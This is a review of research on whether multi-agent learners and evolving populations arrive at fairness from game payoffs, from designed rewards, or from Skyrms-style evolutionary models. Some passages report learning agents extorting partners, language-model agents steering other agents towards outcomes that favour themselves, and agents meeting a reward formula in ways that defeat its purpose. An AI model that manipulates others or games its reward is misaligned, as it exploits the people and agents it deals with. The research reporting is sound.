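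Of the two aversions, α is thus the one that evolves easily, but β makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This fits the study of children in seven societies, where the dislike of getting less was more widespread than the dislike of getting more. In *Reciprocity*, Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006) found a related result for players who could care about both equity and reciprocity. When only material success counted, the players evolved a strong preference for reciprocity but little interest in equity as such.

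A taste for punishing unfairness can also evolve when preferences are hidden, if groups are small. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) uses a simplified ultimatum game in which the proposer either splits 2 units equally or offers a tiny amount ε. Selfish responders accept anything, while vengeful ones reject ε. Everyone in the group plays everyone else in both roles.

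Suppose ε is 0.1, the group has ten members and all proposers are making the unfair offer. A vengeful player gives up 0.1 by rejecting each of its nine opponents' offers, or 0.9 in total. Because nobody plays against themselves, a selfish player meets one more vengeful responder than a vengeful player does, and loses 1.9 from the extra rejection. The vengeful type therefore earns more and spreads. It has this advantage when the group has fewer than 2/ε members, which is 20 here. Proposers then learn to offer equal splits, but only because they fear rejection.

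The same reasoning applies to the fining beam in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A hit subtracts 1 from the return of the agent that fires and 50 from that of its target, which lowers the average return of the other 49 agents by about 1.02. In a population of 50, selection by relative success would therefore hardly discourage fining, even if fining had no other effect. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Consistent with this, agents with individual reward networks fined each other more in Harvest than agents with shared ones.

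*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises an objection to the indirect approach as a whole, which is that models in this approach usually assume people always play an equilibrium given their preferences. This assumption rules out many other strategies. Without it, a preference for helping or hurting others can lose its stability, though in some cases the preference becomes stable again if complex strategies carry a cost.

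### Homo moralis

Hidden preferences need not lead to selfishness if people tend to meet others who share their preferences. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which is the chance that someone with a rare new preference meets another person who has it. σ is 0 under random matching and 1 if people only meet others with the same preference.

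They prove that evolution then favours people with the utility

U = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the material payoff from choosing x when the other person chooses y. The second term is what the player would get if the other person made the same choice, whatever that person actually does. A homo moralis therefore compromises between selfishness and a rule, inspired by Kant, of doing what would be best if everyone did it. The weight κ is the degree of morality, and the stable degree is exactly σ.

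The proof applies to symmetric interactions between two people who don't know each other's preferences, play an equilibrium and can't choose whom they meet. It also requires the stable behaviour to have only one best response. Selection acts on what people do, so any other preference that led to the same choices would do equally well.

In the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before, a homo moralis who meets others with the same κ never cooperates if κ is below 1/4 and always cooperates if κ is above 2/3. Between those values, it cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ). Alger and Weibull calculate that σ is 1/2 for siblings who inherit their preferences from the same two parents, so siblings would cooperate two-thirds of the time. For half-siblings, σ is 1/4, which is just too low for any cooperation.

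Assortment (σ) can also come from sources other than kinship. If people learn their business values at school, σ among business partners equals the chance of going into business with a former schoolmate. If young men learn to hunt in their home village and some then move away, σ within hunting teams equals the share who stay. People could therefore evolve to be quite moral within the family but selfish in a large anonymous market.

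The theory accounts for the main contrast in Wang and colleagues' results. With random partners and individual networks, σ is about 0, so selfish networks should win, whereas with shared networks σ is 1. Intermediate values are untested in Cleanup and Harvest, and the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that σ might need to be quite high.

The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 are the same for an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of payoffs, where they refer to the weight on the other player's payoff relative to its own. But a homo moralis puts no weight on the other player's payoff. Alger and Weibull describe a country where everyone makes the same one of two choices, although each pair would earn more in total if its two members chose differently from each other. An altruistic or selfish visitor would make the other choice, which gives the local partner the highest payoff in the game. A visitor with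 a κ of 1 would choose partly at random, because that is the best rule for everyone to follow, and the local partner would earn less on average.

The theorem therefore supports the evolution of a moral preference, but not of inequity aversion or social value orientation in particular. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) also points out that if the payoffs are sums of money, the preferences of a homo moralis depend only on outcomes and can't explain several regularities in human experiments.

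Alger and Weibull, like Wang and colleagues, impose the matching rule from outside. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) derives it from the choices of the agents, who carry labels and can leave one partner for another. When preferences are hidden, agents in every stable outcome pair only with others who have the same label. Play within a label is efficient if the label can include what the paper calls parochial efficient agents, because their willingness to pair with their own kind breaks up any mixed or inefficient match. No one has to sort the agents, but they still need labels they can recognise, and the efficient play within each label comes without any concern for outsiders.

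### Rewards based on relatedness

William Hamilton's 1964 theory of inclusive fitness offers a biological explanation of why animals help relatives. According to the theory, a gene can spread by making its carrier help other individuals that carry it. Hamilton's rule is that selection favors helping if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) turns this idea into a reward for learning agents. Every agent has a genotype, a list of numbers, and the similarity h between two agents is the share of positions where their lists match. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the other agent's payoff.

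This reward is a weighted sum, as in social value orientation, but the weight h depends on the partner. Agents that match in three genes out of four have an h of 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. This makes cooperation dominant in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, while an h of 0.5, or about 27 degrees, would turn the game into Chicken.

One experiment used 64 agents, one for every possible list of six genes with two variants each. The agents could not see each other's genes, but they could recognise individual opponents and learned a separate response to each. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses c and its opponent gains b. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents for whom h, the fraction of genes they shared, was above c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. If c was 1 and b was 3, for example, they would cooperate with agents that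 shared more than a third of their genes. Without the added reward, they all defected.

In another experiment, the agents had to treat all opponents alike and lived in eight communities of eight genetically identical members each. They cooperated more when there were fewer links between communities, since most of their partners were then relatives. They cooperated a little even without the relatedness reward, and more with it.

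The match with Hamilton's rule is less informative than it sounds, because the rule follows directly from the reward. Cooperating changes an agent's reward by −c + hb, which is positive exactly when h is above c/b. In biology, the rule predicts which genes will spread, but in these experiments the genes neither spread nor died out, and Rosseau and colleagues set the weight on relatives themselves. The experiments show that simple learners can find the behaviour that such a reward favours, but not that selection would produce the reward.

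A relatedness reward allows patterns of cooperation that a single group-wide weight can't. An agent might share 60% of its genes with each of two others that share only 20% with each other, and so cooperate with both while those two fight each other. Rosseau and colleagues plan to study such cases in Neural MMO, a video game world where agents would gather food, fight, reproduce and mutate. Genotypes could then spread or die out, but they would affect behaviour through a reward formula written by the researchers.

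## Experiments that test cooperation on the original payoffs

If a designer rewards agents for being fair, their fairness isn't evidence that the game's own payoffs are enough to produce it. A stronger test is to train agents, or at least evaluate them, on the original payoffs alone. Under these conditions, agents have cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and split money evenly in the ultimatum game. But the results depend on researchers' choices, such as which partners the agents met in training and what the agents could see. Even when agents cooperate, they don't always share fairly.

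### Cooperation, reciprocity and fairness

Selfish players have no reason to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can have one in a repeated game. Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. A player who defects for good gets 5 once and 1 per round after that. Both do worse than a steady cooperator if the discount factor is above 2/3, so mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium under the original payoffs in that case. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, and selfish learners usually end up there.

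Cooperation can also be unfair. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies, which make cooperation the other player's best response while taking most of the benefit. One cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the other player, and never after mutual defection. The table gives long-run payoffs per round, with the strategy's own payoff first.

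| Strategy | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Extortion | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |

Tit-for-tat and extortion are both reciprocal, meaning that they cooperate more with players who cooperate. Only tit-for-tat gives a cooperator an equal share.

### Social preferences in training but not in the test

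Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents with random social preferences, then removed those preferences for the test. At the start of each training episode, the program divided the agents into groups and made each agent's reward a random mixture of its own payoff and those of its group. Agents saw only a noisy estimate of who shared with whom. The noise differed between agents, so one might know it had a partner while its partner did not. Baker expected uncertain agents to learn to judge others by their behaviour.

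In the test, every agent received only its own payoff and had exact information that rewards were not shared. The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2. It had a 10% chance of ending after each round in training, but always lasted ten rounds in the test. Selfish learners always defected. Agents trained with random reward sharing cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more often against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

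Reciprocity never emerged when group members shared all rewards equally and everyone knew who was in which group. Under those conditions, an agent can learn to cooperate when it has a partner and defect when it doesn't, regardless of what the other agent does. It has no partner in the test, so it defects.

Random sharing could be a moral assumption in disguise, because the agents spend part of their training caring about each other. In this game, cooperation is dominant in a single round for an agent that gives more than a third of its weight to the other's payoff. With two agents, half the training episodes involve no sharing, and in the other half an agent's weight on its partner exceeds a third three times out of four. In about three episodes out of eight, then, the designer has given the agent a reason to cooperate whatever its partner does. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

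However, sharing alone was not enough. When Baker gave both agents the same noisy information, they shared as much as before but always defected in the test. When the noise was equally strong for both agents but each saw a different estimate, they cooperated, though often even with a constant defector. Baker also mentions, without figures, that reputations emerged much more reliably in later runs that included preferences for harming others. These results suggest that random sharing works in the Prisoner's Dilemma mainly by giving agents varied partners whose intentions they have to work out.

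This explanation fits Cleanup and Harvest less well. Random sharing raised the collective return in both games to about the level of earlier methods, but uncertainty made no difference, so the gain may have come from the sharing itself. Baker reports only the group's total reward in these games, so it is unclear whether the agents were reciprocal or fair.

In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. They learned to defect more against a player they had only seen defecting than against one they had only seen cooperating. They were less reliable at favouring a partner they had a record of cooperating with, and did so only if they had also trained against many earlier versions of themselves.

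The game Oasis shows how cooperation can make a group less equal. Three agents need food to survive, but there is only enough for two. Each earns 1 for every step it stays alive, loses 100 when it dies, and returns 100 steps later. Deaths among selfish learners were spread fairly evenly. Agents trained with random sharing died less often and earned more on average. But when uncertainty in training was high, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had learned to team up and keep it away from the food. A fair solution would have required all three to take turns being left out.

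### Agents that account for each other's learning

Another line of research gives agents no social preference at any stage. Selfish learners ignore the fact that their partners are learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed the learning rule to take this into account. Their method, LOLA, adjusts an agent's policy θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

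Here V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected returns, θ₂ is the other agent's policy, and Δθ₂ is the change that one ordinary learning step of size η would make to it. The agent therefore evaluates its own policy partly by how that policy will change the other agent's. A partner learns to cooperate if the agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection, but learns to defect if the agent always defects.

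Foerster and colleagues used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of selfish learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. In a separate comparison, the researchers paired the two learning rules with each other. The table gives the average payoff to the agent in the row.

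| | Other is a selfish learner | Other uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent using LOLA earns more whichever rule the other agent uses, so even a designer who cared only about their own agent would choose LOLA. The 2018 inequity aversion experiments offered no comparable reason to give the guilt term to an agent whose partners might lack it.

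In Coins, LOLA agents, unlike selfish learners, learned to take mainly coins of their own colour (about 80%). These agents had direct access to each other's policies, and the figure fell to about 60% when they had to estimate them from behaviour. LOLA also models the other agent as an ordinary selfish learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA, as *COLA* (2022) points out.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to read another agent's policy. Its agents remember many episodes in a row, so they can see how a partner's behaviour changes as it learns. Agents trained only against selfish learners learned to extort them. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

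Groups that included both selfish learners and learning-aware agents came to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Meulemans and colleagues explain that playing against selfish learners makes extortion more rewarding than defection, while playing against other learning-aware agents makes cooperation more rewarding than extortion. They similarly explain why cooperation broke down when LOLA agents looked too many learning steps ahead, since each agent then tried to extort the other.

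The researchers also tested a two-player version of Cleanup in which a hit with the beam temporarily freezes the other player. Learning-aware agents that had trained in mixed groups hit each other less and divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with other methods. But when paired with selfish learners, agents with the same learning rule got their partners to do more of the cleaning.

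### Cooperation from varied partners

Selfish learners can cooperate without a special learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on their own payoffs in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy specified the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents could remember the whole episode but were not told what kind of partner they had.

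Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with one another. They did so both with a new algorithm that predicts how the game will continue and with A2C, a standard method closely related to the A3C algorithm used in the 2018 inequity aversion experiments. When the researchers removed the random strategies or told agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps and tested each one separately with the new algorithm. Agents that face many strategies learn to work out their partner's strategy during an episode and adapt to it. Because they adapt, another learner can extort them. When two learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

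This is the closest of these experiments to showing that cooperation can come from payoffs alone. The agents' rewards don't favour cooperation, and neither do the random strategies as a group, which on average cooperate half the time however their partner behaves. But many of the individual strategies do respond to how they are treated. The partners in Madhushani and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma varied in altruism but did not respond to how they were treated, and the selfish learner trained with them always defected. The comparison suggests that selfish learners need responsive partners more than altruistic ones to learn to cooperate, although the two studies used different games and algorithms.

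The researchers still chose the pool of strategies and hid the partners' identities. Hiding identities also matters in theory. If two rational, selfish players are certain of each other's type and know when the game will end, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that the same players may cooperate for much of the game if each instead thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat.

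Influencing how a partner learns doesn't always lead to cooperation. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents steered other language-model agents towards outcomes that favoured the steering agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and towards outcomes that benefited both in a Stag Hunt and a modified Prisoner's Dilemma.

### When several outcomes are fair

In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, steady mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff, so an experiment can't show whether agents that settle on it have learned anything about fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, used a repeated game in which players can cooperate without receiving equal payoffs. Two players each choose option B or option S and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

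| | Other chooses B | Other chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Option B has the higher total payoff, and option S gives both players the same payoff. Tossing a shared coin to decide between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, and has the highest Nash welfare of the three. A reasonable person could defend any of them.

LOLA agents that trained together learned to coordinate on one of two efficient options, but the choice varied between pairs even with the same payoffs and learning rule. When Stastny and colleagues matched agents from different training runs, many of the new pairs failed to coordinate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, LOLA agents from different runs cooperated without difficulty.

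Stastny and colleagues also built agents that can switch between several standards of fairness when they detect that a partner follows a different one. These agents coordinated more often, but the designer had to write the list of standards. A flexible agent also gives way to a partner that accepts only its own preferred standard.

### Even splits in the ultimatum game

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, trained selfish learners to play the ultimatum game repeatedly. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the money, and the responder chose one of the same three amounts as the least it would accept. Both saw the previous round's offer and demand. The learners used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward expected from each action in each situation.

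The agents ended up offering and demanding an even split about 85% of the time. Otherwise they mostly settled on 0.3. Fair splits were common only if agents changed their estimates slowly and weighted future rewards heavily.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why the discount factor γ matters. Suppose a responder who has been getting 0.3 refuses one offer, and the proposer then offers 0.5 from the next round on. Refusing is worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ) and accepting 0.3 every round is worth 0.3/(1 − γ), so refusing is better if γ is above 0.6. Zheng and colleagues got mostly fair splits with γ at 0.9 and almost none with γ at 0.1.

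For a low offer of l, the threshold is 2l. When l is 0.45, the threshold reaches 0.9, which equals γ, so holding out no longer brings any gain. In the experiments, nearly all splits were even when l was 0.1, about 80% when it was 0.25, and about half when it was 0.45. The learners seem to have found a way to bargain that increased their rewards, and they used it less as the gain shrank.

Agents chose at random 1% of the time, which let a responder discover that a higher demand can earn it more. But this exploration can also undo an even split, because a responder that happens to lower its demand loses nothing at first, and the proposer may then learn to offer less. Once both agents had formed strong preferences, random moves rarely changed them, so each pair's final split depended on what happened early in training.

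Zheng and colleagues placed 50 agents in a line and had them play their neighbours, and more than 80% of choices were again fair. The network explains even less in this study, because each agent kept separate tables for each neighbour, which made the line a collection of two-player games. The network has a larger role in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, where its structure helped learners agree on a common strategy. However, some agents played a fixed strategy representing the outcome the designer wanted, so the network helped to spread a standard that the designer had supplied.

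How agents learn also affects fairness. In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023), simulated people copy those who earn more. According to the paper, this kind of imitation often leads to highly unfair outcomes, with offers and demands both falling towards zero. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study that found more fairness among Q-learners on a two-dimensional grid than under imitation.

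The result of Zheng and colleagues depends heavily on what the proposer can see. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with proposers that saw their own last offer but not the responder's demand. With no reward for fairness, both players then settled entirely on 0.3. The models of evolved preferences behave similarly, since a taste for rejecting low offers is most advantageous when proposers can see it. People in laboratory experiments usually learn whether the responder accepted their offer, so they see less than the proposers in the original experiment but more than those in the repeat.

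Zhang and colleagues restored even splits by rewarding responders for equal payoffs. The proposers were selfish but learned to offer half because responders demanded it. In another version, both players saw everything and both received the fairness reward. Almost all offers were then even, but responders rewarded only for fairness chose all three demands about equally often. They had no reason to avoid a demand of 0.8, which makes an even offer fail, because leaving both players with nothing counts as perfectly equal. The equality agents of Tennant and colleagues had the same flaw.

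The small number of possible offers also limits what these experiments show about fairness. The designers included an even split among the three choices but left out nearby alternatives such as 0.4 and 0.6. Selfish learners with more options might settle on a range of different splits, as the LOLA pairs did in the game with options B and S.

### Rewards and penalties that agents give each other

Agents can also change one another's incentives by rewarding each other. In LIO ("learning to incentivize others"), each agent learns how much to reward other agents for their actions. The recipients train on the original payoffs plus these rewards, which come from other learners and not from a formula that the designer wrote.

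Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, report that LIO agents cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma but did much worse after the researchers rescaled the payoffs, because the size of the payments they had learned no longer fitted the game. Inequity-averse agents failed at both scales. The change of scale can't explain their failure, although the paper presents it as another case of sensitivity to changing rewards. Multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the penalties in the inequity-aversion formula by ten, so the game's equilibria stay the same. More likely causes are the chosen weights or the mutual defection equilibrium, which inequity aversion never removes. Changing the payoffs' proportions, however, does change the β needed to remove greed, which is 1/3 in the paper's version of the game and 0.4 when the payoffs are 5,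 3, 1 and 0.

Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, adjusts agents' rewards by comparing them. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour sends back its own average reward minus that amount, and DRIVE adds this difference to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's. Suppose a defector has earned 5 from a cooperator whose average is 0. The difference is −5, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5. This swaps their payoffs, which makes cooperation dominant in any Prisoner's Dilemma. Altmann and colleagues report that DRIVE also sustained cooperation in longer games with changing rewards, where earlier methods failed.

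With more than two agents, DRIVE creates reward as well as transferring it. Suppose one agent eats an apple while its four neighbours eat nothing and average 0.1 each. By the paper's formula, the eater loses 0.9 once, but each neighbour gains 0.9, so a single apple produces a total reward of 3.7. Agents learn to cooperate under exchange rules that the designer wrote and enforces, and they can't refuse to take part or misreport what they earn.

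In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues studied how agents learn to punish, using a game in which agents foraged for berries, some of them poisonous with a delayed effect. Agents learned to avoid the poison better when others punished them for eating it. They did better still when a pointless rule also banned a harmless berry, because it gave them more practice at enforcing rules. The agents learned to enforce and obey the rules, but the designers chose which berries were forbidden and built the game to mark offenders and reward agents for punishing them.

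In 2023, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues gave agents an added reward for punishing in line with their group, but did not specify what the group should punish. The agents could see every punishment in the group and learned from these examples which behaviour it disapproved of. Norms emerged, and the researchers examined when these norms benefited the group. The added reward gives an agent no reason to prefer a fair norm to an unfair one that the others enforce.

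## Arguments over whether designed rewards show that fairness was discovered

Researchers who add a fairness term to agents' rewards face the objection that they supplied the fairness themselves. Defenders of the experiments can make four replies, each of which supports part of what the results seemed to show. In the 1990s, philosophers had a similar dispute about models in which fair behaviour evolved without a fairness term. Critics of those models objected mainly to an assumption about who plays against whom.

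### The circularity objection

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In these experiments, agents behave fairly when their effective payoffs include a fairness term.
2. The designer wrote that term and chose its strength.
3. Therefore, the agents' fair behaviour is not evidence that payoffs alone produce norms of fairness.

Both premises are true of most of the experiments, though selfish learners sometimes share fairly evenly in Harvest and one research group let the reward term evolve. The main question is therefore what "payoffs alone" means.

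If "payoffs alone" means the effective payoffs, the claim is close to trivial, because an agent that learns successfully does whatever its effective payoffs favour. A designer who rewarded agents for keeping the river dirty could say just as truthfully that payoffs alone had produced a dirty river. If the phrase means the given payoffs, the claim is substantial, but groups with a fairness term can't be used to test it because they never learn from the given payoffs alone. Only the selfish learners in the same studies learn that way, and in Cleanup they mostly failed to cooperate.

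Game theorists face the same ambiguity with people. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) point out in *Models and Reality* that people who care enough about each other can rationally cooperate in what looks like a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the players' utilities define the game, these people aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Few researchers say outright that fairness was discovered. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, J. McKenzie Alexander writes, about models without a fairness term, that commitments such as fair division "may be derived from the principled action of boundedly rational, self-interested agents". Hughes and colleagues start from the premise that "many, but not all, human individuals have inequity averse social preferences", so they attribute cooperation to that preference and not to the given payoffs. The objection that fairness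 was built into the reward therefore applies less to their claims than to those of anyone who cites their results to support a claim like Alexander's.

### Reply: people really do dislike inequality

Hughes and colleagues took inequity aversion from economists, who had used it to explain how people behave in experiments. A model can use a preference to explain cooperation without explaining where the preference comes from.

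This reply preserves the conditional conclusion that if enough members of a group dislike inequality, they can learn to cooperate even in a long game where no single action counts as cooperating. That was worth finding out, because economists had worked out the effects of inequity aversion only for much simpler games, and the agents might have failed to learn.

Giving agents a reward that penalizes inequality doesn't explain why people dislike it. The agents also resemble people only loosely, because the researchers chose the reward weights that worked best instead of taking them from human data. If agents with weights measured in people had cooperated, the results would be better evidence about why people cooperate.

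### Reply: the term only speeds up learning

If the fairness term only gives agents an early signal of later harm, cooperation was already worthwhile under the given payoffs, and the circularity objection fails. This explanation fits Harvest better than Cleanup. Removing the term from agents that already cooperate, then continuing to train them on the given payoffs, would test it directly. Cooperation should last if it was worthwhile all along, but in Cleanup it should decline as agents discover that they can stay in the orchard instead of cleaning.

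The test would have to run for a long time. Hughes and colleagues note that agents learn to defect by trial and error, and that a cooperative agent may not switch if its first clumsy attempts at defecting earn too little reward. Cooperation could therefore continue for a while simply because the agents have not yet learned to defect well.

Even complete success would not support the defenders' claim that fairness was discovered. If leaving apples to regrow benefits each agent that does it, agents that learn to leave them have learned prudence, which requires no concern for how the harvest is divided.

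### Reply: agents still discover how to be fair

The inequity-aversion formula compares rewards and contains nothing about rivers or apples. Agents trained with it learned to clean the river, and in one group two of the five did most of the cleaning. McKee and colleagues' agents learned to leave for the river before the orchard was bare. The designers specified none of this, so the agents did discover ways to satisfy the reward.

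Agents discover less when the reward specifies more of their behavior. The reputation reward left them less to discover than inequity aversion did, and training a language model to copy calculated moves left almost nothing to discover.

Agents also discover how to satisfy the reward formula in ways that defeat its purpose. Tennant and colleagues' equality agents could settle into mutual defection, and responders rewarded only for equality in the ultimatum game often left both players with nothing. These agents had learned what the formula rewards, which in these cases was not fairness.

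A fairness term in the reward does not guarantee a fair division of labour. Barrett and colleagues observe that many people would reject an equal split if one person had invested more in producing the resource. By that standard, the agents that clean the river should get more apples than the others, but the inequity-aversion formula does not include work.

### Reply: evolution could have produced the preference

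Wang and colleagues aimed to "remove the hand-crafting of intrinsic motivation" by letting the reward term evolve. They present the result as "a potential mechanism for the evolutionary origin of social inductive biases", meaning built-in tendencies that make cooperation easier to learn. Their experiments show that a cooperative preference can arise without anyone writing its formula.

But random meetings would not have favoured altruism, so the researchers had to arrange who played with whom or which agents shared a reward term, and the circularity objection applies to that arrangement instead. This is still progress, because researchers can separately investigate who meets whom in a population. William FitzPatrick describes one possibility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism*. If early humans rarely had friendly contact with outsiders, someone who cared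 about whoever was nearby would mostly have helped relatives and people able to return the favour. This general concern might also have required fewer resources than carefully choosing whom to help. FitzPatrick cautions that modelling how altruism could evolve does not show that it evolved that way.

### Skyrms's model of equal division

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to explain fair division without assuming any preference for fairness. Two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to more than the cake, both get nothing. The simplest version has three strategies, and the table gives the row player's payoff.

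| | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 1/3 (modest)** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Demand 1/2 (fair)** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Demand 2/3 (greedy)** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Skyrms used the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average and becomes rarer when it earns less. The model can represent genetic inheritance or people copying those who do well.

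If players meet at random, the population can end up in either of two stable states. In one, everyone demands half. In the other, half the players are greedy and half are modest. Both types then average 1/3, and a third of the cake is wasted because greedy players meet each other and modest players leave some unclaimed. A newcomer who demands half would average only 1/4, so fairness can't spread. In a version with ten slices, Skyrms found that the population reached equal division from about 62% of starting points.

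Skyrms then assumed that players tend to meet others with the same strategy. If a share x of the population uses a strategy, the chance that one of its users meets another rises from x to x + e(1 − x), where e is the strength of this tendency. For a rare strategy this chance is close to e, so e is the same quantity as σ in Alger and Weibull's theorem. When e is 0.2, nearly every starting population ends up fair. Skyrms called the result "a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice".

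Players in this model care only about cake, so their effective payoffs are the same as their given payoffs. The model therefore provides a kind of test that the experiments with fairness terms can't.

### Objections from D'Arms, Kitcher and others

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why players should meet others who use the same strategy. Relatives or people with the same teachers might share a strategy. But Skyrms wanted the explanation to also cover people who choose strategies by reasoning, and such people would have preferences about whom to meet. Fair players would look for each other, greedy players would avoid each other, and modest players would have no preference because they always get 1/3.

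The next table shows what happens when a few fair players enter a population of greedy and modest players, whose average payoff is 1/3. The values follow from the two papers' formulas for pairing players, though only the first two rows use cases that Skyrms analysed.

| How players meet | Payoff to a fair newcomer | Can fairness spread? |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.25 | No |
| Every type meets its own kind more often (e = 0.2) | 0.35 | Yes |
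| Only fair players meet their own kind more often (e = 0.2) | 0.30 | No |
| Fair players seek each other and greedy players avoid each other (both at 0.2) | 0.25 | No |

Fairness can spread once e exceeds 1/6 if every type meets its own kind more often, but e must exceed 1/3 if only fair players do. Skyrms's result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that greedy players also meet each other more often, because those meetings lower their earnings.

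In D'Arms and colleagues' simulations, the set of starting points that led to the mixture of greedy and modest players grew by about 67% when greedy players avoided each other. It grew by roughly another 13% when finding a suitable partner reduced a player's payoff.

Barrett and colleagues added another strategy, which demands 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. If everyone uses it, they average 1/3, while a newcomer who demands 1/2 averages only 1/4. Fair division is therefore not the only strategy that can resist newcomers once everyone uses it. The choice of permitted strategies affects the result here, as it did when researchers gave learners in the ultimatum game only three possible offers.

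Kitcher's *Games Social Animals Play* (1999) distinguishes behaving fairly from caring whether others do. Skyrms's model can explain why people demand half of a shared cake, but not why they resent someone who demands more, because a greedy newcomer earns less and dies out anyway. D'Arms argued in 2000 that such a model even makes guilt look unnecessary, since losing the cake should be enough to discourage greed.

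Hughes and colleagues' agents pose the opposite problem. Their rewards include simple stand-ins for guilt and envy, which help explain how the agents behave but not where the guilt and envy came from.

Kitcher also doubted that human ancestors often played anything like this game. One animal was usually stronger and could take what it wanted, and no referee would confiscate the cake. Weaker animals could have formed coalitions in response. A weak animal might also do well by accepting poor offers, because stronger partners would then choose it more often. The learning experiments offer some support for these concerns. In Baker's game Oasis, two agents learned to team up and keep a third away from the food, and selfish learners in an early version of Harvest managed the apples partly by excluding their rivals.

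### Skyrms's answers

In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, Skyrms answered part of the criticism with proofs. When every type meets its own kind more often than chance and e is 0.2, any population that includes some fair players ends up entirely fair. This holds under the replicator dynamics and any other rule that makes strategies with above-average payoffs spread and those with below-average payoffs shrink. It also holds under small changes to the model's equations.

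Even when players meet at random, fair players take over once they make up more than 70% of the population. They then earn at least 0.35 on average, while modest players earn 0.33 and greedy players earn at most 0.2.

Skyrms conceded that larger changes to who meets whom can bring the greedy and modest mixture back, and wrote that the models only "begin that story". He suspected that stronger sorting of the kind D'Arms and colleagues described would make the mixture unstable again, but left the question open. In *Reply to critics* (1999), he also defended the choice of a bargaining game, arguing that bargaining matters at least as much to the social contract as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

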